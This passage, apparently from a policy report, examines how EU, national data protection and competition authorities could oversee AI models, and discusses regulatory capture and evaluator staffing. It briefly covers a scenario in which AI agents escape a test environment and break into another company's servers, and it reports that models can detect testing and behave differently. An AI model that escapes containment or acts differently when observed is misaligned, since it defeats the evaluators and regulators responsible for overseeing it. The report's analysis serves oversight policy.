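If the exemption covers the incidents, the police could still investigate. EU countries must make it a crime to break into a computer system, and French prosecutors could open a case if the victim's servers were in France. But under the EU's minimum rules, the offence requires intent. An AI agent cannot be a defendant, and prosecutors would struggle to show that OpenAI's staff meant to attack Hugging Face. Some countries might be able to prosecute a company for failing to supervise its employees, but normally only if an employee committed the offence.

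National cybersecurity authorities could act faster. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, many important companies must give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. These duties fall on the organisation that suffers the attack. The authority can help that organisation recover, warn others and, if NIS2 covers the organisation, order it to improve its security. But the authority cannot use the victim's report as a basis for inspecting an American company's test environment. If the agents had stolen personal data, data protection authorities would also have a role.

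Victims could sue for damages, but Gori foresees a difficulty here too. Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. Courts would have to decide whether it is enough for an AI company to say that it did not want the agent to escape, or whether they should examine what it did to prevent the escape.

All these bodies would act after an attack, and each would deal mainly with victims in its own country. None could require a company to secure its test environment before the next test. This would leave a gap, because the bodies with legal power over the attack would have no practical way to examine the model that caused it.

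### What a single enforcer would change

If the AI Office supervised all four products in the example, it could examine the bank's filters and the model in one investigation, without waiting 30 days for information to pass between authorities. It could decide whether to order a repair to the model or a workaround in the product. Modifying a model would no longer change a firm's supervisor. The problems of divided enforcement would mostly affect the products that people rely on for loans, medical treatment and justice.

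Merging the AI authorities would only partly remove the separate channels for incident reports, because the reporting systems under financial and medical device law would remain.

A single enforcer would have no more power than the AI Office has today over an unreleased model in a laboratory, or over an intelligence service's software. It would still depend on companies to disclose incidents, and it could not order them to fix flaws that broke no rule. These gaps come from what the Act covers, so lawmakers would have to amend it to close them. The national security gap would be harder to close, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

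## What national data protection authorities did with AI models

Data protection law gives national authorities power over the companies that make frontier models, which the AI Act does not. Since May 2018, national data protection authorities have enforced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers almost any use of information about identifiable people. Developers train large models on huge amounts of such information, so these authorities have had to apply the same EU law to OpenAI, Meta, X and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their enforcement is the closest thing so far to a test of national oversight of frontier models, although it concerns privacy and not safety.

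### How the one-stop shop works

Suppose a woman in Vienna complains that an AI company trained a model on her photographs without a legal basis. The company has its main EU establishment in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) becomes the lead authority. The Austrian authority is still a "concerned" authority, and so is any other authority whose residents are substantially affected by the training.

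After investigating, the DPC must send a draft decision to the concerned authorities, which have four weeks to object. If nobody does, the draft binds them all. If the DPC accepts an objection, it revises the draft and the others have two more weeks to object. If it rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where all the national authorities sit. The EDPB has one month, or two in complex cases, to decide by a two-thirds majority. If it cannot reach that majority, it has another two weeks to decide by a simple majority. The DPC must then adopt a final decision that follows the EDPB's.

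The GDPR gives national authorities more power over each other's decisions than the EU competition network does. A majority of data protection authorities can overrule the lead authority, which must circulate its draft decision even when it proposes to take no action against the company. But the other authorities cannot object until there is a draft, and the GDPR sets no deadline for producing one.

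The urgency procedure in Article 66 lets a concerned authority impose measures on its own territory for up to three months and ask the EDPB for an urgent decision to make them permanent. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, used this procedure in July 2023 to temporarily ban Meta from advertising based on people's online behaviour without their consent. In October the EDPB told Ireland to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area.

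If a company has no establishment in the EU, there is no lead authority, and each national authority can act for its own territory.

### How the EDPB changed Irish decisions

Because so many technology companies are based in Ireland, its Data Protection Commission (DPC) has led most of the biggest cases. In four of them, the other authorities forced it to impose a much larger fine than it had proposed.

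| Case | Complaint or inquiry began | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information given to users | December 2018 | €30–50 million | €225 million | August 2021 |
| Facebook, legal basis for advertising | May 2018 | €28–36 million | €210 million | December 2022 |
| Instagram, legal basis for advertising | May 2018 | €18–23 million | €180 million | December 2022 |
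| Facebook, data transfers to the US | August 2020 | None | €1.2 billion | May 2023 |

The final fines add up to about €1.8 billion, nearly 17 times the maximum Ireland had proposed. In the advertising cases, the EDPB also rejected the DPC's view that Meta could rely on its contract with users as a legal basis for personalised advertising. Without the objections, Ireland's more lenient reading would have applied throughout the EU.

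These decisions took from two years and eight months to four years and seven months. One part of the advertising complaints took longer. In January 2025, almost seven years after the original complaint, the General Court confirmed that Ireland had to investigate Meta's handling of sensitive data (PPC Land, 2026). The DPC has not become much faster since. In September 2026 it fined Google over location data in an investigation that began in 2020 (The Irish Times, *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches*, 2026). Companies don't have to pay until a court confirms the fine. The DPC has collected barely €20 million of the about €4.5 billion in fines it has imposed (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026).

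The EDPB made no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, although national authorities completed 572 one-stop-shop procedures in 2025 alone. According to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, the EDPB sees this as a sign of growing consensus. That may be right, since Ireland now knows what the other authorities will accept. But the lack of binding decisions also means that no dispute about an AI model had reached the EDPB by the end of 2025, three years after the launch of ChatGPT.

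### Italy and ChatGPT

OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so every national authority could act against it. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy. The Garante conditionally suspended the ban on 11 April. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

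Data protection authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023 but did not ban it. The European Data Protection Board set up a taskforce to coordinate the investigations, but the taskforce published only preliminary views in May 2024.

OpenAI registered an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug. On 15 February 2024 the DPC recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment and so became the lead authority. Other authorities sent their files to the DPC, but the Garante, which had notified OpenAI of formal charges three weeks before the recognition, kept most of its case. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for failing to report the data breach and for training its models without first identifying a legal basis, among other things. It also ordered a six-month publicity campaign in the Italian media.

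The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision in full on 18 March 2026, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Garante had argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before Ireland's authority became the lead authority, and it had sent Ireland only those it considered ongoing. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless an authority has already adopted a final decision. The court reasoned that judges would otherwise have to examine the infringement before deciding which authority had the power to investigate it.

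The GDPR has no express rule for a company that opens its first EU establishment in the middle of a case, so the court's solution is reasonable but open to challenge. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, argues that the court took power from Italy without showing that Ireland had gained any. The DPC's power comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not exist when ChatGPT was launched. If the DPC has no power over that period either, nobody can punish what OpenAI did then.

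Only Italy's authority had adopted a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT. Shortly after the Italian fine, an official from another country said that country's decision was ready and about to be published, but as of March 2026 it had not been. Four years after the launch, there is still no standing decision on whether OpenAI trained the original models lawfully.

PPC Land notes that the Rome court made no finding about why OpenAI set up the subsidiary when it did. Dublin is an obvious choice for an American technology company, so the timing does not prove that OpenAI was looking for a different regulator. Still, opening an office there changed OpenAI's data protection authority, while Amazon could not choose its competition authority even by going to court.

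### DeepSeek, without an EU office

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in Europe in January 2025. The company told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January, and the ban was still in place in March 2026. Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded that DeepSeek was unlawfully sending users' data to China, and in June 2025 she reported the app to Apple and Google so that they would consider removing it from their German stores. The Irish authority included DeepSeek in its programme of talks with AI developers.

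About a dozen European authorities have been investigating DeepSeek in parallel, according to *Establish, Then Escape?*. They are examining much the same app and the same data transfers, so the contrast between a ban in Italy and talks in Ireland comes close to real divergence, and falls short only because most of the investigations have not produced a decision. Under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could also end the investigations by opening an EU office before the authorities finish.

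### Meta's pause and the questions Ireland asked

Meta planned to start training its models in mid-2024 on public posts by adult European users of Facebook and Instagram. In June the DPC persuaded it to pause. In September the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models in general, noting that the national authorities had no common position.

National authorities disagreed about whether large language models store personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that they do not, because training turns text into numerical parameters. If so, a company that trained a model unlawfully might still be free to use it. If the parameters do contain personal data, everyone who runs the model is processing that data and needs a legal basis.

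The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered four questions from Ireland:

- **Is a model trained on personal data anonymous?** Not always. The chance of extracting people's data from the model, and the chance of obtaining it through ordinary queries, must both be insignificant.
- **Can a developer train a model without consent, on the basis of "legitimate interests"?** Yes, if it has a lawful and clearly defined interest, cannot achieve it in a less intrusive way, and does not override people's rights.
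- **Can a company rely on the same basis when it puts the model into use?** The same test applies.
- **What happens if the training was unlawful?** If the model is anonymous, its later use can still be lawful. If it still contains personal data, the answer depends on the case, and another firm that uses the model should check how the developer trained it.

The Opinion therefore set the tests but left national authorities to apply them in almost every case. Two authorities could both follow it and still disagree about whether the same model was anonymous. National authorities also choose the remedies, up to ordering a company to erase a model.

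Still, the EDPB produced the Opinion in only 15 weeks. An opinion does not bind a company, but if an authority fails to follow it, the EDPB can make a binding decision. A similar body could give national AI authorities a common reading of the law much faster than the Court of Justice did in the hotel-booking case.

### Dublin, Hamburg and Cologne

Meta resumed its plan in May 2025. It had rewritten its notices, made it easier for people to object, removed some identifying details from the data and added filters to the model's output. The DPC let the training go ahead. But it did not approve Meta's use of the data or find it compliant, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, which reports the same about LinkedIn.

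A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction against Meta, and the Hamburg data protection authority began an urgency procedure that could have led to a temporary German ban. On 23 May the court refused the injunction, taking the provisional view that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. Hamburg dropped its procedure a few days later in favour of a common European approach. In August another German court, in Schleswig, refused a similar injunction because it saw no urgency.

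Germany and Ireland therefore ended up with the same practical result. The Cologne court said after a quick hearing that the training was probably lawful, while the Irish lead authority had spent almost a year without taking a position on whether it was lawful. A later ruling against Meta would be hard to enforce, because a company cannot easily remove particular people's posts from a trained model.

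### Grok and the cases of 2026

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) was tougher on X, whose chatbot Grok runs on models from xAI. In August 2024 it applied to the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' public posts for training, the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. Within days, X promised to stop using posts from May to August of that year, and it made the promise permanent in September. The promise did not settle whether the training was lawful, and in April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into that question.

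The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened another inquiry in February 2026 after people used Grok to create sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the European Commission had already opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act in January, and that French criminal investigators had raided X's Paris offices. The three investigations rest on different laws, so they can reach different results without contradicting each other. But X has to answer to all three over one product, and the one-stop shop coordinates only the data protection authorities.

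Most recently the DPC has turned to AI agents, which can read a user's email and messages. In November 2026 X suspended training on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people (POLITICO, cited in EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026)). Several other large companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could read. On 4 December the DPC announced that they had dropped these plans (Data Protection Commission, *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026)). The DPC considers such training a breach of the GDPR, and because it is the lead authority for these companies, its view protects people in every member state.

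### Quick intervention or several legal positions?

On a favourable reading, national authorities acted when no central body could. Italy intervened ten days after the ChatGPT bug, more than a year before the AI Act became law. Ireland stopped Meta before the training began. Cross-Border Data Forum argues that OpenAI and others would not have made these changes voluntarily, which is plausible, at least for the changes that followed directly from an order or a lawsuit.

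The less favourable reading is that the authorities treated the same product differently under the same law. In April 2023, people could use ChatGPT in every EU country except Italy. DeepSeek's legal position also varied between countries. PPC Land cites a March 2026 analysis of 19 sets of guidelines and enforcement actions, which found deep disagreement, despite an apparent consensus, about which legal bases developers may use for training.

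The evidence supports the favourable reading better for emergency measures than for final decisions. The Italian ban lasted less than a month, and the improvements to ChatGPT remained after it ended. The authorities rarely contradicted each other in final decisions, mainly because they made so few. Companies changed their products under pressure, and authorities moved on without ruling on the underlying question. This leaves smaller developers with little idea of what the law allows, since they cannot tell which of Meta's concessions the GDPR required and which Meta made to end the dispute.

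If only one authority had been responsible from the beginning, oversight of ChatGPT would have depended on that authority's willingness to act. Ireland has intervened repeatedly since 2024, but its earlier draft decisions on WhatsApp and Meta suggest that it would not always have acted first. Another authority's power to act in an emergency was therefore valuable, and the AI Act has no equivalent for models.

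### The new rules on procedure

In November 2025 the EU adopted Regulation 2025/2518 to make cross-border GDPR cases faster and more predictable. Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation* identifies delays in handling complaints and differences between national procedures as the main problems. The regulation sets common conditions for accepting a complaint (Pingen, 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*). It also gives complainants and companies the right to see provisional findings and respond to them.

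Under the deal negotiators reached, authorities will have 15 months to complete an investigation, with up to 12 more in complex cases, according to Eubelius' *New European GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases on the way*. Simpler cases have a limit of 12 months. The DPC took about two years to produce its WhatsApp draft, so it would have met the 27-month limit for complex cases. Its draft in the Facebook and Instagram advertising cases took about three years and five months, which would have exceeded that limit by more than a year. The regulation should therefore help most with the slowest cases, but it does not limit how long companies can spend fighting a fine in court.

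The new rules apply from 2 April 2027 (Arthur Cox, 2025) and only to new cases, so they will not cover the Grok inquiries. They also leave the headquarters rule unchanged, so a company can still influence which authority supervises it.

### How much of this applies to safety

A data protection authority can learn a great deal about a model from documents, such as which posts Meta plans to use, what it tells users and how people can object. Between 2021 and 2025 the DPC discussed about 180 AI products with their makers and read thousands of pages of risk assessments and other papers (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Much of this work took place before launch, and *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Data Protection Commission, 2026) describes it as voluntary for the companies. For example, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in the EU in July 2025, the DPC reviewed its risk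 assessment, asked for a demonstration and obtained clearer information for users.

Safety oversight also requires an authority to test the model, because the developer may not know whether it can break out of a test environment or help someone build a weapon. The result can depend on the prompts, tools and time that the testers use. If the Irish and French authorities tested one model and disagreed, the EDPB could adopt a binding decision by majority vote, but that decision could still be wrong. Few national authorities could run such tests, and the GDPR cases give no reason to think that 27 of them would do it well.

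The lessons about jurisdiction carry over better. Ireland's data protection authority is the lead authority for OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and X because they have their EU headquarters there. If the EU gave national authorities power over frontier models and used the same headquarters rule, one country would supervise most of the leading developers, and the others would depend on its speed and judgment. The other authorities would need at least the power to object to its decisions and to act alone in an emergency.

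Data protection authorities also have a clearer power than the AI Office to act before a model is released. The GDPR applies when a company uses personal data for training, whether or not it releases the model, so the DPC could stop Meta before training started. The AI Office's power over unreleased models is in doubt because of the research exemption. But data protection authorities can act only to protect personal data, so they would have no grounds to intervene if a company trained a dangerous model entirely on lawful data.

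## Capture, independence and staff at both levels

An authority can have every legal power it needs and still not investigate a company. Its government may want the company to prosper, or its officials may not understand the technology well enough to see what is wrong. Outsiders can rarely tell which reason applies, because they see only that there was no investigation. Both problems can occur at national or EU level.

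### How an industry captures its regulator

The classic account of capture is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by the American economist George Stigler. He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that rules which really hurt an industry are the exception. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

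Stigler gives the example of American railways, which were losing short-distance freight to trucks around 1930. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and so did not compete with the railway, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railways mostly carried long-distance freight, for which trucks competed less.

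The public rarely stops rules that favour a few firms, because each person loses too little to fight them. The firms each gain a lot, so they will pay for lobbyists, support politicians' campaigns and offer jobs to former officials. According to ProMarket (2021), an economics publication, Stigler took this point from Mancur Olson, who had argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones.

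Frontier AI fits capture theory well because a handful of companies make the models, while the risks are spread over about 450 million people in the EU. But a captured regulator could also be strict. Stigler expected industries to use the state mainly to keep out rivals, so large AI companies might support expensive testing rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. A national authority might also be strict with American companies and lenient with those from its own country.

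### When two regulators are harder to capture than one

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) uses a mathematical model to show that dividing powers among several regulators can protect against capture. Suppose an AI model has two dangerous flaws, and a report of either would cost the company €100 million in delays. If one supervisor knows about both flaws, its silence is worth €100 million to the company. If two supervisors each know about one, the silence of either is worth nothing unless the other also keeps quiet, so the company has to win over both.

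*Regulatory capture and banking supervision reform* (Boyer and Ponce, 2012) applied the idea to banks and reached the same conclusion. In *Supervision architecture and regulatory capture* (Boyer, 2013), a version presented at the European Central Bank, an honest committee sits above the supervisors. To keep them honest, it pays them more for reporting a problem than the bank would pay them to hide it. The bank would pay less to a supervisor who has only part of the information, so the committee can pay less too.

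The result depends on the committee being honest and on the supervisors not making a joint deal with the bank. Boyer also acknowledged that two supervisors cost more and that one may get better information.

Having two supervisors protects against capture only if both examine the same company. If each of 27 authorities alone supervises the companies based in its country, a company needs to win over only one authority. Competition law gives better protection, because a second authority can open a case that the first one dropped. The AI Act offers similar protection for most products, but not for frontier models.

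Some evidence from banking supports the theory. Fraccaroli's *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans* compared 116 countries between 1970 and 2016. Among countries with a high risk of capture, those where the central bank shared supervision with a separate agency had significantly fewer bad loans. In other countries, sharing made no clear difference. The study used perceived corruption to measure the risk of capture. Countries that share supervision may also differ from the rest in other ways. The study counted supervision as shared only if the two bodies were really separate, so it excluded France, where the governor of the central bank chairs the supervisory agency.

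### American banks and their alternating examiners

The best measurements of how local and central supervisors apply the same rules also come from banking. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal regulators have taken turns examining most American banks with a state charter. The federal regulator is either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, which insures deposits. Examinations take place every 12 months, or every 18 for small banks. State and federal examiners rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble).

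*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2014) used this rotation as a natural experiment. Banks usually choose their regulator by choosing their charter, so simply comparing strict and lenient regulators would also compare different kinds of bank. Under the rotation, a schedule determined which regulator examined a bank, so the researchers could compare the ratings each regulator gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010.

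Federal examiners were stricter. They made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, which depends most on the examiner's judgment. While a federal examiner was in charge, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

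Stricter examiners are not necessarily right, but states with a larger gap between state and federal ratings had more bank failures, and their banks were slower to repay government aid after the financial crisis. An individual bank whose gap was one standard deviation larger was about 40% more likely to suffer severe distress later. Agarwal and colleagues accept that these correlations do not prove that leniency caused the failures.

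In an open letter about a draft of the study, the state regulators' association, CSBS (2012), objected that state and federal examiners consult each other throughout, so the study could not treat their ratings as independent. This is probably true, but consultation should make the ratings more alike, so it cannot easily explain why they differed. CSBS also noted that the draft's figures showed the FDIC was more likely both to downgrade and to upgrade banks. In the 2013 version, the FDIC made 60% of the downgrades but only 46% of the upgrades among the banks it shared with the states.

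Its best objection was that the most damaging failures of the financial crisis happened at large banks under federal supervision. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, answered mainly to a federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the same agency in 2007, as its previous federal regulators were becoming more critical. A central supervisor can therefore be lenient too, and if there are several, companies can look for the most lenient one.

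### Why the state examiners were more lenient

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations and found that the local economy mattered most. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50% larger, so state regulators were most lenient when banks were most likely to be in trouble. State officials have more reason than federal ones to worry about the local jobs and loans lost when a bank closes.

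State examiners were also closer to the federal standard in states that spent more of their budget on training and had more examiners with over five years' experience. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the size of the budget relative to the banks' assets made a measurable difference.

The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation. States whose examiners more often moved to private finance were stricter, whereas the "revolving door" theory predicts that examiners who hope for a job in finance will be soft on banks. The researchers attribute this result to banks hiring the most able examiners. However, they used the same figures on job moves to measure staff quality and to test the revolving door theory, so the two effects could partly cancel each other out.

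In their January 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that industry capture explained some of the differences between states. CSBS called this an insult to state officials, and the later versions dropped the claim. In the published abstract, Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap to the weight that regulators give to the local economy and, "to some extent", to the regulators' resources.

Whether this counts as capture depends partly on the definition. A state official who spares a weak bank to save local jobs is putting another interest ahead of the purpose of the law, even if nobody has offered the official anything. Rules against bribery or conflicts of interest would not prevent this, but a supervisor from outside the local economy might. The study recommends letting such a supervisor step in automatically in hard times and at larger banks.

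### What competition law did about weak authorities

Regulation 1/2003 gave national authorities most of the enforcement of EU competition law without guaranteeing that they would be independent or well staffed. Some were weak, as later reforms showed. According to the European Commission's *Transposition of Directive 2019/1 to empower the competition authorities* (2024), some countries had to remove ministers' control over their authority. In others, the authority had lacked the power to order changes to a company's conduct or structure, or to impose temporary measures on its own initiative. Weak authorities can lose complainants' trust, as in the Polish freight case, where a complainant did not trust the authority to act against a state-controlled company.

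The Commission proposed the ECN+ Directive in 2017, after a decade of experience with the new system. Under Article 4, the staff of a competition authority may not seek or take instructions from the government or anyone else. Governments may not dismiss the authority's decision-makers for doing their job properly, and must appoint them by a clear and transparent procedure. The authority must be free to set its own priorities. Article 5 requires the authority to have enough staff, money and technology, and lets it decide how to spend its budget. The Directive's preamble says that fines should not directly finance an authority, so that it has no financial reason to fine companies.

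Twenty-two countries missed the February 2021 deadline for putting the Directive into national law, and the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against all of them. By December 2023 only Estonia had yet to do so. The Commission concluded that the new rules had strengthened independence in most countries, and that a few authorities had received more money or staff.

In late 2024, a few countries still allowed government officials to take part in the authority's proceedings, and several did not clearly define what misconduct could get a decision-maker dismissed. A few did not guarantee the authority sufficient resources or required government approval for some of its spending. The Commission considered it too early to judge how the Directive was working in practice, so its report is mostly evidence about what national laws say. Ministers can still informally press an authority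 to drop a case, even where the law protects its independence.

Even so, the Directive gave the Commission specific rules to enforce. It can check whether a law allows ministers to dismiss an official, whereas it would struggle to prove that an authority had quietly done a minister a favour. But after the EU decentralised enforcement in 2004, it took nearly 20 years for almost all countries to put these safeguards into law.

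### Poland's AI regulator and the ministry

The AI Act had an independence rule from the start, but a much vaguer one. Article 70 requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". They must also have adequate money and equipment, and enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI. Every two years, governments must report to the Commission on whether these resources are adequate. But Article 70 has no rules on who may appoint or dismiss the head of an authority, or who controls its budget, so Hungary could give the role to a government minister.

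Poland plans to create a regulator called the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI). According to Króliński (2026), in *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, earlier drafts of the law gave the regulator its own office with a separate legal identity, but the finance ministry objected to the cost. In the February 2026 draft, the daily enforcement staff would belong to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, which also makes the government's AI policy.

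The members of KRiBSI would still make the decisions, and some of them would represent the competition authority and the regulators for finance, broadcasting and telecoms. This should make it harder for the digital ministry to dictate a result. But the members can decide only the cases that reach them. If the ministry needed staff for another project, or did not want an inquiry into a company it was supporting, it could slow the work on a case without instructing the members.

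EU law requires data protection authorities to have "complete independence". In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled against Austria over a similar arrangement, partly because the office of its data protection authority was part of the Federal Chancellery. The AI Act's wording is weaker, so the Polish plan might survive a challenge. Oversight of police and border AI systems would have stricter protection, because the Act generally assigns it to data protection authorities or bodies with similar independence.

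### France and Mistral

France has more reason than most countries to protect an AI company. Mistral is the EU's best-known developer of large models, and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, is a shareholder. If French authorities supervised Mistral's models, they would face much the same pressure to be lenient as a state bank examiner supervising the largest local employer. Leniency towards national champions was one of the concerns behind the EU's banking union, according to *Curtailing Capture through the European Banking Union*.

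The AI Act mostly avoids this problem because the AI Office supervises Mistral's models and, with some exceptions, the products Mistral builds on them. French authorities can still favour French firms that build on other companies' models, but authorities in other countries can act against the same products.

The French government can still influence the rules themselves. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the makers of large models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral was lobbying for lighter rules at the time, with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and held shares in it. The three governments may also have sincerely believed that strict rules would harm European companies. The final Act kept binding rules despite their opposition.

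### Pressure on the Commission

The AI Office does not have the independence that EU law requires of national competition authorities. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the office is part of the Commission department responsible for digital policy and is not a legally independent body. The same department promotes the use of AI in Europe. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, but nothing separates the AI Office from the Commission's own trade and industrial policy. The 27 commissioners, including those responsible for trade and industry, take major decisions together.

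The US government has openly tried to influence the EU's AI rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The same week, the Commission dropped its proposal for a directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, denied that American pressure was the reason and said the aim was to cut bureaucracy. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice for model providers. The Commission published the code in July, about two months late.

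European governments and companies wanted changes too. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the AI Act in June 2025, and in July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. A Commission spokesperson said there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards were not ready.

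It is hard to say how much of this was due to pressure. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, states that American lobbying for deregulation has influenced how the EU applies the Act, but does so in one sentence and doesn't trace how. The standards were in fact late. If Washington mainly wanted to stop the duties for model providers, which matter most to the large American companies, it failed, because those duties and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on schedule.

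A competition case shows more clearly how trade policy can affect enforcement. In September 2025 the Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising technology when the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised concerns, according to Reuters. The EU was waiting for the United States to lower its tariffs on European cars. The Commission postponed the decision in response, but fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later. Outsiders learned of the delay only because somebody told reporters, and they would be less likely to hear of an AI inquiry that officials decided not to open.

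A national authority and the Commission are vulnerable to different kinds of pressure. One company can dominate a small country's economy, but hardly that of the whole EU. However, the Commission negotiates trade for all 27 member states, so a foreign government that uses tariffs as a threat has good reason to target it. Central supervision therefore protects well against a government that favours a local company, but much less well against foreign trade threats.

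### Thirty-six people

The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in late July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Commission put the whole Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but many of them work on research funding, innovation or the rules for AI products.

Thirty-six people is a small staff for this work. The Commission's guidance names four systemic risks: biological attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. If the unit divided its staff equally among them, nine people would cover each risk across every company. Epoch AI lists 33 models above the legal threshold, or about one per person. If the number rises to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, as forecast, each person would have about three to nine models unless the unit grows. Many of these models are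 no longer at the frontier and need little attention, but a new one could take a team several weeks.

In May 2026 five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks. They included Brando Benifei, Parliament's former negotiator, and Axel Voss, a German conservative.

National staffing figures are harder to find, partly because many countries have been slow to name their authorities. The Commission estimated that the work transferred by the Digital Omnibus would require 117 posts across the member states, only about four per country, compared with 53 at the AI Office. The Commission had an interest in making its proposal look efficient, but it is plausible that the AI Office would need fewer staff, since 27 national authorities would each have to learn about the same chatbots.

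### What it takes to evaluate a frontier model

Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires biologists who can judge its answers. Testing it for cyberattacks requires security specialists, and engineers who can build a test environment the model cannot escape. Evaluators also need enough computing power to run the model many times, and access the provider might prefer not to give. The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, in the months before August 2026. Since then, the Office has been able to demand access.

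Evaluators need more than access to a model. Rost compares AI evaluation with nuclear inspections. An inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one, but someone testing a model's abilities must understand what the model is doing. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, with up to 80% accuracy in research Rost cites, and may then behave differently.

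An authority without enough expertise has to rely on what the company tells it, so it may reach the same decisions as a captured authority even if its officials are honest and under no pressure. The American bank study suggests that more staff would not be enough, since examiners' training and experience mattered there and their number did not. Experienced AI evaluators mostly work for the companies or for organisations the companies pay, and a public authority can rarely match their salaries.

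### Is scarce expertise a reason to have one enforcer?

The Polish government justified a single national regulator by arguing, in Króliński's summary, that AI specialists are rare and that public bodies would compete for the same few people if every regulator had to build its own team. France, by contrast, plans to involve 14 bodies.

The argument is even stronger for the EU as a whole. If the 36 people in the AI Office's unit were spread equally over 27 authorities, most countries would have one evaluator and some would have two. If a serious evaluation takes a team of 12, the AI Office could run three at once, while no national authority could run any. To give every country a unit of 36, the EU would need 972 evaluators, all examining the same models.

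Central supervision also has drawbacks. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), a working paper of the European Central Bank, weighs a large supervisor's economies of scale against its greater distance from the banks and its possible lack of specialised knowledge. Distance matters little for frontier models, because a model's parameters are the same in Brussels as in Lisbon and most developers are American anyway. It matters more for products, since a Portuguese health inspector is more likely than an official in Brussels to notice that nurses in Porto are ignoring an AI tool's warnings.

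The AI Office therefore needs information from national authorities, and they may not always have a good reason to collect it. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2017) models a central supervisor that makes the decisions but relies on local supervisors for information. The local supervisors may gather more or less information than they did before centralisation, depending partly on how far their aims differ from the centre's. An official in Lisbon who expects the AI Office to ignore a warning about an AI model will probably not spend a month documenting it.

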